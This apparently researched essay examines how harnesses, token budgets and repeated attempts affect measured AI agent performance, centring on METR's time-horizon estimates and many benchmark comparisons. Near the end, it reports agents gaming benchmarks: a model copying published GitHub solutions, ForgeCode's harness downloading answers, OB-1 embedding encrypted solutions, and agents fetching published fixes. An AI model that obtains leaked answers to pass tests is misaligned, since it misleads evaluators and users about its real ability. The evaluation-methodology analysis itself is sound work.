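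At least in the earlier tests, METR's suite also had enough hard tasks to reveal an advantage from Claude Code or Codex. For its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task, and got about 10 hours. METR considered this far too high for any real agent, because the method takes the luckiest agent's result on each task. But it shows that the tasks left room for a harness to improve considerably on the measured 2 hours 42 minutes.

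METR had another reason to think it was not missing something large. It sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. OpenAI said that it had shared any elicitation techniques known to help drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR assumed for its assessment that both statements were true.

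The assurance makes it less likely that OpenAI was using a far better harness internally. OpenAI had also shared other benchmark scores with METR, which, like the horizon, pointed to a mild improvement over GPT-5. But OpenAI could not have shared techniques it had not yet discovered. It also had reasons to prefer a modest result, because METR was judging whether further development of the model would be dangerous.

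METR projected that on a pessimistic extrapolation OpenAI's models might reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. A harness that lengthened horizons by half would have raised the projection to about 20 hours, so METR could reasonably say that a better scaffold was unlikely to change its conclusions. The same gain would matter a great deal to a customer planning a project around the agent.

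A horizon that slightly underestimates what agents can do on METR's tasks can still greatly overestimate what they can do on messier real work, so it is not necessarily a lower bound there. In the same report, METR treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on what agents could do in the real world, because agents rarely perform as well there as on benchmarks.

In spring 2026, online critics renewed the lower-bound argument, claiming that METR's chart had underestimated the best agents since Claude Code and Codex came out because much of developers' gains in 2025 came from harnesses. They had overlooked METR's comparison and corrected their post when a reader pointed it out. A METR researcher replied that the organisation had tested both products and, before them, other agent scaffolds from the research literature.

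The critics also objected to METR's wide confidence intervals. The METR researcher agreed they were wide but said that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant. By the same reasoning, the difference between two harnesses on one suite is less uncertain than it looks from their separate intervals. This strengthens METR's case against a very large harness effect, but the February test is still not precise enough to rule out a smaller, useful one. Both sides agreed that METR needed more long tasks. METR staff said they were working on this, and that good long tasks are hard to make even with enough money.

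### Models trained with their own harness

Another argument for the products is that companies can train their models with the same tools the products use. A model trained on thousands of problems with one file editor may make more mistakes with another. If so, METR's general scaffolds would put such models at a disadvantage.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve language models through further training, found that models did better in their developers' own harnesses than in the open-source OpenCode. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 19.7% in Codex and less in OpenCode. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could not use the study's custom scaffold effectively in an early pilot, and the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.8. They later ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether their scaffold was limiting the results.

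A poor match between model and harness can clearly hurt performance, but this doesn't show that a model does best in its developer's harness. METR tries a new model on development tasks before choosing a scaffold, so it would probably notice if the model could barely use its tools. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better in Codex than in OpenCode, but it seemed to do much worse in Codex than in METR's main scaffold. These findings are compatible because OpenCode and METR's scaffold are different harnesses, and the tasks were also different.

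Training with a product could shorten a horizon measured without a user. A model that has learned to stop and report to a developer may stop too soon in an automated test, even if familiar tools would help it edit files. This may partly explain why Codex did badly on METR's tasks, though nobody has separated the effect of these habits from that of familiar tools. The most direct test would run GPT-5-Codex or a newer specialised model in both Codex and METR's scaffold, with the same tasks and the same instructions about working alone.

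### Better harnesses against better models

Some of METR's defenders argue that the choice of harness matters little because a new model improves performance more than months of work on harnesses. They point out that METR worked hard on its scaffolds but gained much less from this than from six months of model development.

The horizon figures mostly support them. At a doubling time of 131 days, six months of progress multiplies the horizon by about 2.6. Nearly all of the ranges for Claude Code and Codex fall below that multiple. A harness that lengthened the horizon by a fifth would equal about five weeks of progress, and one that lengthened it by 60% would equal about three months.

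*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, compares three newer models in three harnesses across 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model explained 2.7%, and the harness explained 0.3%. Variance is a squared quantity, so typical differences between the models were about three times as large as those between the harnesses. These shares of variance depend on the choice of models and harnesses, and including a very weak model or a badly broken harness would change them.

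However, a new model does not always bring a large gain. On the older suite, METR's estimates, published about three and a half months apart, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an 18% increase. A harness that lengthened GPT-5's horizon by a fifth would have matched that increase, but METR's February test could not reliably detect a gain that small.

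A customer can also use both a better harness and a newer model, since a better harness can help with the model already available and may still help with the next one. The argument is a good reason for METR to spend its limited time measuring new models before it refines its scaffolds. It is a much weaker reason to assume that a horizon measured in one harness will hold in another, particularly now that the strongest agents are attempting tasks many times longer than those METR used to compare harnesses.

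## Experiments with larger token budgets and repeated attempts

To check whether an agent had enough tokens, METR plots the horizon against the number of tokens used. At increasing token amounts, up to the full budget, it counts every run that had not finished by that point as a failure and calculates the horizon. For example, a run that submits a correct answer after 6 million tokens counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 7 million.

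If the curve levels off well before the limit, a larger budget would probably add few successes. If it is still rising at the limit, some agents may have needed more tokens.

When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code had not clearly plateaued by the 8-million-token budget. Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, so METR measured the horizon again with 32 million. In preliminary results, the horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget probably wasn't a huge factor. One rerun of one model could still have missed a modest gain.

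The curve was still rising at 8 million tokens, yet a budget of 32 million made little difference. This is probably because the agents knew their budget. An agent that submits after 7 million of its 8 million tokens might have submitted the same answer much earlier with a budget of 4 million. In a July note on measures of agent ability, METR (2026) pointed out that cutting long runs short is equivalent to running with a smaller budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. The curve therefore probably understates what agents can do with small budgets, which makes the benefit of the last few million tokens look larger than it is.

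### Tests in which more tokens helped

The clearest gains come from cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes runs of up to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The security company Irregular ran its own tests alongside AISI's, with a limit of 1,000 turns, and paid from less than $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

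AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such gains into horizons. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks went from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model. The twentyfold increase thus lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold, or by 50% to 60% per doubling on average. At that rate, the fourfold increase for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would have more than doubled its horizon.

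The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours as of May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI normally keeps to a limit of 2.5 million tokens to make results comparable over time. Without this limit, the newest agents succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks longer than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also succeeded every time on the sixth.

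AISI also tests agents on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that an agent has to attack over many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. All of these runs would have failed with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

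Software tasks can require even more tokens. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code. They had 1 billion tokens per attempt in the original experiments, except on the largest programs, which had a different budget. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt for its leaderboard. An agent must pass every test, including some it has never seen.

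Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Opus 4.7 spent $251 on a nearly perfect copy of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, and a single run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600. Many software benchmarks stop an agent after $1 to $10. Under such a limit, Opus 4.7 could not have finished gotree, and the benchmark would have recorded a failure caused by the budget.

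### Where extra tokens stop helping

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of budget across several kinds of work. They ran six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in one simple ReAct-style scaffold with compaction. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been saved. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

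The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of each benchmark's usual range to the larger budget in the experiment. The last column divides this gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
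| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget grew by little more than a third. The gain per doubling of the budget was nearly as large as in mathematics, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs and add features in existing codebases, they had almost nothing left to gain from a larger budget.

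Software agents benefit from larger budgets when they start from small ones. AISI reported that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. METR's budget of 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 was already near the top of that range. If METR's tasks resemble those in SWE-Bench Pro, this would help explain why increasing the budget to 32 million tokens made so little difference.

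Some tasks need more tokens partly because they involve more work. AISI took the successful run with the fewest tokens, by any agent, for each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, and found that token use rose with the time the task takes a person. Very roughly, a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, a one-hour task needs millions and a one-week task needs billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these largely determine a strong agent's horizon.

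More tokens also help an agent more when it can tell it hasn't finished. In MirrorCode, the agent can run its program against the visible tests as often as it likes and use each failure to decide what to work on next. An agent attacking a simulated network can see whether it has gained access to a machine. An agent answering a medical question in HealthBench has no tools and nothing to test its answer against, and every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

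On SWE-Bench Pro, the models had tools but often stopped using them. When McFadyen and colleagues gave the models no feedback, 92% of runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and 8% used up their budget. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs did. A larger budget can't help an agent that has settled on a wrong answer, although a harness that made it look for errors might.

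McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. For cybersecurity models from the past year, AISI found that the horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so its flat result at 32 million tokens is weak evidence about models from late 2026, especially on week-long tasks.

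### Six attempts instead of one

A user can also use extra tokens to retry a task from the start. Retrying helps more when the agent failed by chance than when the task is beyond its ability. METR found that, among tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on each of the tasks with mixed results. With one attempt per task, its success rate is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 50%. Now give it six attempts and a perfect checker, which recognises a correct result whenever there is one. The agent still solves the third it always solves and still fails the third it always fails. It misses a task with mixed results only if all six attempts fail, which has a probability of 1/64. The success rate is then

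1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 1/64) ≈ 66%

Fully independent attempts would give the 98% mentioned earlier. The table applies the earlier conversion rule, with GPT-5's slope of 0.81, to the more realistic case in which attempts are not fully independent.

| Attempts | Success with thirds as for GPT-5 | Horizon multiplied by | Success if all attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 1.5 | 75% |
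| 3 | 62.5% | 1.9 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 66% | 2.3 | 98% |

Six attempts would lengthen a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to about five and a quarter hours. The rule holds at that length only if about a third of five-hour tasks also have mixed results. If the attempts were independent, the same rule would multiply the horizon by more than 160, so the independence assumption is probably wrong.

Assuming an even chance on the middle third of tasks is a simplification. If the agent's chances on those tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, six attempts would give a success rate of 62% and multiply the horizon by 1.8. But GPT-5 might still be able to do a task it failed six times out of six. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all six more than half the time, and might well succeed with more attempts.

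If the user stops at the first correct result, allowing up to six attempts per task lets the agent solve more tasks but raises the number of attempts per solved task from two to about four and a half. The agent makes about three attempts per task on average, because it uses all six on every task it can't do.

McFadyen and colleagues compared repeated attempts with a single long run using the same total number of tokens. At their largest budgets, splitting the tokens between ten attempts and counting a success if any of them worked raised the success rate from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench. With GPT-5's slope, gains of this size would multiply a horizon by about 1.2 and 1.4. The gains are smaller than in the example partly because each attempt had only a tenth of the tokens, and partly because the agent could already submit many answers in the single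 run.

Splitting the token budget across separate attempts on SWE-Bench Pro helped only once the total reached somewhere between 23 million and 30 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each attempt was too short to make much progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long run.

### Why users seldom have a perfect checker

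All these gains from repeated attempts depend on someone being able to pick out the correct result. METR can do this because it has written a scoring program for each task. A user who wants a script to convert old records usually has a few examples and can see whether the script crashes. To check every converted record automatically, the user would already need the correct output, which is what the script is meant to produce.

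Repeated attempts can be harmful when the checker is imperfect. Suppose it accepts every correct result but also a random quarter of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first result it accepts. With six attempts in the example above, the agent delivers correct work on 60% of the tasks instead of 66%, and wrong work that passed the check on another 34%. The share of accepted results that are correct falls from 80% with a single attempt to 64% with up to six, because on tasks the agent can't do, it gets six chances to produce a wrong result that passes.

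Much professional work has no automatic test, and METR notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. A person can choose among six versions of a design or report, but reviewing them takes time and may cost more than producing them.

Other ways of choosing an answer have limited benefit. METR cites experiments by Bradley Brown and colleagues in which taking the most common answer, or using a model to rate the answers, stopped helping after several hundred attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that scoring only the first or last answer in a run, instead of counting the run as a success if any answer was correct, lowered success on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

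Some users do have a nearly perfect checker. A company rewriting an old program in a new language can compare the two programs' outputs, much as MirrorCode does. For work like this, a published horizon based on single attempts may be well below what the agent can do.

### Comparing harnesses at equal cost

METR gave each model the same number of tokens in both harnesses, but the costs may still have differed. Providers charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and least for text it has read recently. A harness that resends the same conversation many times may therefore use far more tokens than another without costing much more. An equal-cost comparison would have to measure spending in money, including spending on subagents, raters and checkers. METR recommends also counting the cost of experiments, which can be large if an agent trains models as part of its task.

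Equal spending limits don't ensure a fair comparison either, because harnesses can spend different amounts within them. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared SPELL, an experimental harness, with Codex on 80 command-line tasks. SPELL had a limit of $5 per task and Codex had none, but the researchers considered the comparison fair because no SPELL run reached $5. The limit therefore didn't hold SPELL back, but the two harnesses may still have spent different amounts, and one might have solved more tasks only because it spent more.

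Suppose harness A costs $2 per run and succeeds half the time, while harness B costs $6 and succeeds 60% of the time. For $6, a user can run A three times. With a perfect checker and the same split of tasks into thirds as before, A then succeeds on 62.5% of the tasks and beats B. If the user can't tell which of the three results is correct, A stays at 50% and B is better. A fair test should therefore give both harnesses the same information about whether their work is correct, preferably the information a real user would have. It should also treat repeated attempts as part of the harness and count them against its budget.

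The test would also need several budgets, because the better harness at $2 may not be the better one at $50. The evaluator should run the agents separately at each budget and tell them the budget and the scoring method. The budget could be a limit for each task or an average over all tasks. An average would favour a harness that stops early on hopeless tasks and saves the money for others, which is useful in a product.

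For each budget, the evaluator could then report the horizon and the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. Reporting the cost per success alone would favour a harness that solves only easy tasks.

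Running each of METR's 228 tasks six times, at AISI's average of $10 per run, would cost nearly $14,000 for one model in one harness at one large token budget. Testing that model in two harnesses at four such budgets would cost about $110,000. Tasks that take a person several weeks would cost much more, since one MirrorCode run cost $2,600.

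## The same model in different harnesses on other benchmarks

METR found no clear difference between its own scaffolds and the two coding products. On other benchmarks, switching harnesses has changed the same model's score by as little as less than one percentage point and as much as nearly 50. Most of the very large gaps occurred when one harness lacked something the tasks required. Mature coding harnesses usually score within a few points of each other, though some cost several times as much to run as others.

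### Large differences

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of the questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a complete plan before using any tools. On the 86 harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

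The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 is probably too large. It leaves out runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's API, which mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. The fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the crashed runs may have been on harder questions, and leaving them out may bias the comparison. The ReAct loop also had a different browsing tool and no text editor, so the gap doesn't come from the loop alone. Starace ran the models with their built-in reasoning turned off, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than usual.

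Gaps of this size also appear on other benchmarks. Running in Claude Code nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. The gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

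Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standardised scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both scores from a leaderboard page by the vendor Morph and acknowledge that public scores like these are observational, since different teams built the harnesses with different amounts of effort.

The benchmark also had serious problems at the time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks. It also found that one frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that the model still solved only 237 of those once GitHub was blocked. The other 114 make up about 16% of the benchmark. There is no evidence that Opus 4.5 did this in Claude Code, but if Claude Code had web access and SEAL did not, copying alone could explain a gap of 9.5 points.

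Taken at face value, the gap converts into a horizon with the earlier rule and GPT-5's slope of 0.81:

ln(0.554 / 0.446) − ln(0.459 / 0.541) = 0.217 + 0.164 = 0.381

exp(0.381 / 0.81) ≈ 1.6

A four-hour horizon would become one of nearly six and a half hours. Slopes between 0.77 and 1.0 give factors between 1.6 and 1.5.

This conversion assumes that the whole gap comes from the harness and that Claude Code adds the same log-odds to short and long tasks. It also uses a slope that METR measured with a different model on different tasks, and it treats the benchmark's tasks as equally long. If their lengths typically vary by a factor of two or three, the multiplier rises slightly, to about 1.7. METR found that Claude Code and ReAct performed almost identically with the same model, which makes a factor of 1.6 unlikely on METR's own tasks, but the test was too imprecise to rule it out.

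### Small differences between mature harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never compacts the conversation. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which shows how much of a difference between harnesses could be luck. On the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

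*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers broader office and software work, such as updating records or preparing a report, and gives partial credit for finished parts. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models and 39.2 points for the small model Qwen3.8-27B. The table lists these results alongside other comparisons.

| Benchmark | Source | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Gap between harnesses for one model (points) |
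|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, harder questions | Starace | 5 | 3 | 86 | 6 to 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified, without the 45 hardest tasks | Liu and Han | 4 | 3 | 445 | 1.8 to 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 | 3 | 642 | 0.9 to 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 0 to 8 |
| Harness-Bench, general tasks | Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 274 | 5.0 to 39.2 |

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's scores each stayed within a two-point range across three harnesses: mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi. Only Inkling had a large gap, solving 84.1% of tasks in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, all the gaps except the largest were small enough that they could be due to chance.

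Token use and cost differ much more. Vats and Golev found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in every harness. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks.

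A harness that sends little text with each request can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps. Liu and Han measured the instructions and tool descriptions that each harness sends at every step: 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task as OpenCode. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps on a typical hard task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each extra step resends a longer conversation.

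*Does the Harness Matter?* (Huang and Sun, 2026) reports a similar result on *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of difficult computer work. Scores varied by 18 points between models in one harness, but by only 5 to 6 points between harnesses with one model. Huang and Sun also built ALE-Claw, a deliberately small harness. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks in Codex and 23.0% in ALE-Claw. Running the benchmark's three sets of 67, 55 and 38 tasks cost $570 in Codex and $326 in ALE-Claw.

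When a model solves nearly every task, a small gap in percentage points can mean a large gap in horizon. On 391 of Liu and Han's easier tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Under the conversion rule, those two points correspond to a factor of about 1.6 in horizon, as large as the one from SWE-bench Pro. The 90% interval for the gap is 0.4 to 3.9 points, which corresponds to factors from 1.1 to 2.9. These factors are not very reliable, because a few faulty tasks can determine the result so close to 100%. But they show why we can't use a nearly solved benchmark to establish that a harness has no effect on the horizon. Claude Code had no lead on the 45 harder tasks, which are more informative.

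### When a harness suits one model and not another

Some harness effects depend on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. In Harness-Bench, Kimi-K3 averaged 66.0 across the seven harnesses, and Claude Code averaged 65.9 across the ten models. Both are about a point above the overall average of 65.0, so if the two advantages added up, Kimi-K3 would score about 67 in Claude Code. It scored 60.0, Kimi-K3's lowest result in any harness. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, scored highest in Claude Code.

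None of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models did best in Codex on the general tasks, which counts against the idea that a model does best in its developer's product. Two of the three did best in Codex on tasks involving images or other media, but there were only 26 of these.

An interaction between model and harness may not carry over to another benchmark. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that when a response reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, while OpenCode ended the run. This happened in 34 OpenCode runs, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, the model's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but could be chance. On Harness-Bench, however, the same model scored highest in OpenCode, at 65.1, compared with 25.9 in Goose.

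Yao and colleagues tested whether choosing a separate harness for each model improves results. They chose the harnesses on one part of their tasks and tested the choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and hardly changed the average score. Most of the visible differences between pairings of model and harness were thus too small or too unstable to exploit.

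A harness can also change which tasks a model solves without changing how many. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code and Codex on 47 game-development tasks. The model completed 18 tasks in each harness, but only ten were the same. Someone able to recognise a working game could therefore run both harnesses and finish 26 tasks instead of 18.

Some of that gain would come simply from having a second attempt. Liu and Han ran two Qwen models twice in each harness and looked for tasks on which one harness in a pair succeeded and the other failed both times. The same harness succeeded in both runs in five cases, and the successful harness changed in seven, so there was no sign that any harness was reliably better on particular tasks. Outcomes in GameASG-Bench differed on 34% of tasks, well above the 13% in Liu and Han's reruns, but game development may be less predictable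 than fixing bugs.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far harnesses agree on the ranking of models. They analysed 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, most of which used only two harnesses. For a benchmark with many tasks, their measure is approximately

agreement = V(model) / (V(model) + V(pairing))

V(model) is the variance in ability that persists across harnesses, and V(pairing) is the variance from advantages that particular models get in particular harnesses. If every model gained equally from a better harness, V(pairing) would be zero and agreement would be 1.

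Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on the hard version of CORE-Bench. Model-harness pairings account for more than five times as much variance as models do on Online-Mind2Web, and about a sixth as much on CORE-Bench. The 0.151 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because every new task runs in the same few harnesses. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. They also estimated an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models do in which tasks they do best on. Liu and Han's results suggest the opposite, perhaps because they compared three capable coding harnesses, while the leaderboard also includes general-purpose ones.

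Scores can change between harnesses even when the rankings largely agree. CORE-Bench had the highest agreement on rankings of the nine benchmarks, but Opus 4.5's accuracy on it nearly doubled in Claude Code. A harness that raised every model's score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged and lengthen every horizon.

### Chance and leaked answers

Small test sets can exaggerate harness effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) ran three models on 15 tasks from tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in each of the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's average reward by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. But each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, and the paper reports that chance variation between single attempts is about as large as the spread between scaffolds.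 None of the differences was statistically significant. Since 0.267 is also the largest of many differences, much of it could be luck.

Differences between harnesses can also vary from run to run on larger tests. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 445 tasks. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Liu and Han calculated that a test with 445 tasks detects a true difference of five points about four times in five. With 45 tasks, a difference of 13 points goes undetected about half the time.

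Leaked answers are a worse problem, because rerunning doesn't remove them. The coding agent ForgeCode originally scored 81.8% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Tensorlake's *ForgeCode* (2026) presented this result as evidence that a harness can improve a model's performance. The Terminal-Bench team then found that ForgeCode starts by writing itself a file of instructions, and that in several runs this file contained a solution it had downloaded from the internet. The team rescored those runs, and ForgeCode's score on clean runs fell to 71.7%.

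The team described two other harnesses that contained answers or tests. OB-1 stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. Pilot uploaded each task's tests while setting up the agent, which its developer called an accident. In all three cases, the leaderboard score would have implied an ability that neither the harness nor the model had.

An agent can also find the answers itself if its harness lets it search the web. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Blocking it on the machine where the agent works may not be enough, since some harnesses run their web tools elsewhere, so the SWE-Bench Pro V2 team disabled those tools as well. Otherwise, a harness can get the top score because its search tool is good at finding published fixes,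 which would not help a customer whose bug has none.

### When the harness matters most

A capable model can score poorly if its harness is badly connected to the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM 5.1 on 350 software tasks in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter, the code that links the harness to the benchmark, and 71.2% with a full one.

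Most of this gap of more than 50 points came from the output format. The scoring program accepts a solution only as a patch that it can apply to the original code. It couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches from the minimal adapter, compared with fewer than 1.5% from the full adapter. Of the minimal adapter's patches that it could apply, about 62% were correct. The full adapter collects changes directly from the edited files, so the model doesn't have to write a patch.

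With full adapters, GLM 5.1's scores across seven harnesses ranged from 62.9% with GenericAgent to 73.1% with Hermes Agent. Running the whole benchmark cost $86 with GenericAgent and $389 with Hermes Agent. With the smaller Qwen 3.6-flash, the gap between these two harnesses was 24 points instead of 10. A weaker model may depend more on a harness that guides it or gives it another chance to recover.

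The measured effect of a harness also depends on the harness it is compared with. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Their minimal harness had wordy tool descriptions, no compaction and no way to retry failed tool calls. The fullest one fixed all three problems, checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. Scores were 8.5 points higher in the fullest harness than in the minimal one for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and 13 points higher for GLM-5.1. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

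That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. The researchers chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard but deliberately chose harnesses that differed, so the harness was bound to look more important than the model. They also found that the models' ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons, but in two of the three harnesses the models scored within three points of each other, a gap small enough that rerunning the benchmark could change their order.

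The minimal harness did badly in this test, but mini-SWE-agent, which is also minimal, kept up with Claude Code in Liu and Han's. One likely reason is the step limit. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task, while some models in Liu and Han's test took more than 100 on hard tasks. A harness that prevents wasted steps will solve more tasks under a tight limit, but a model with enough steps can often recover without that help.

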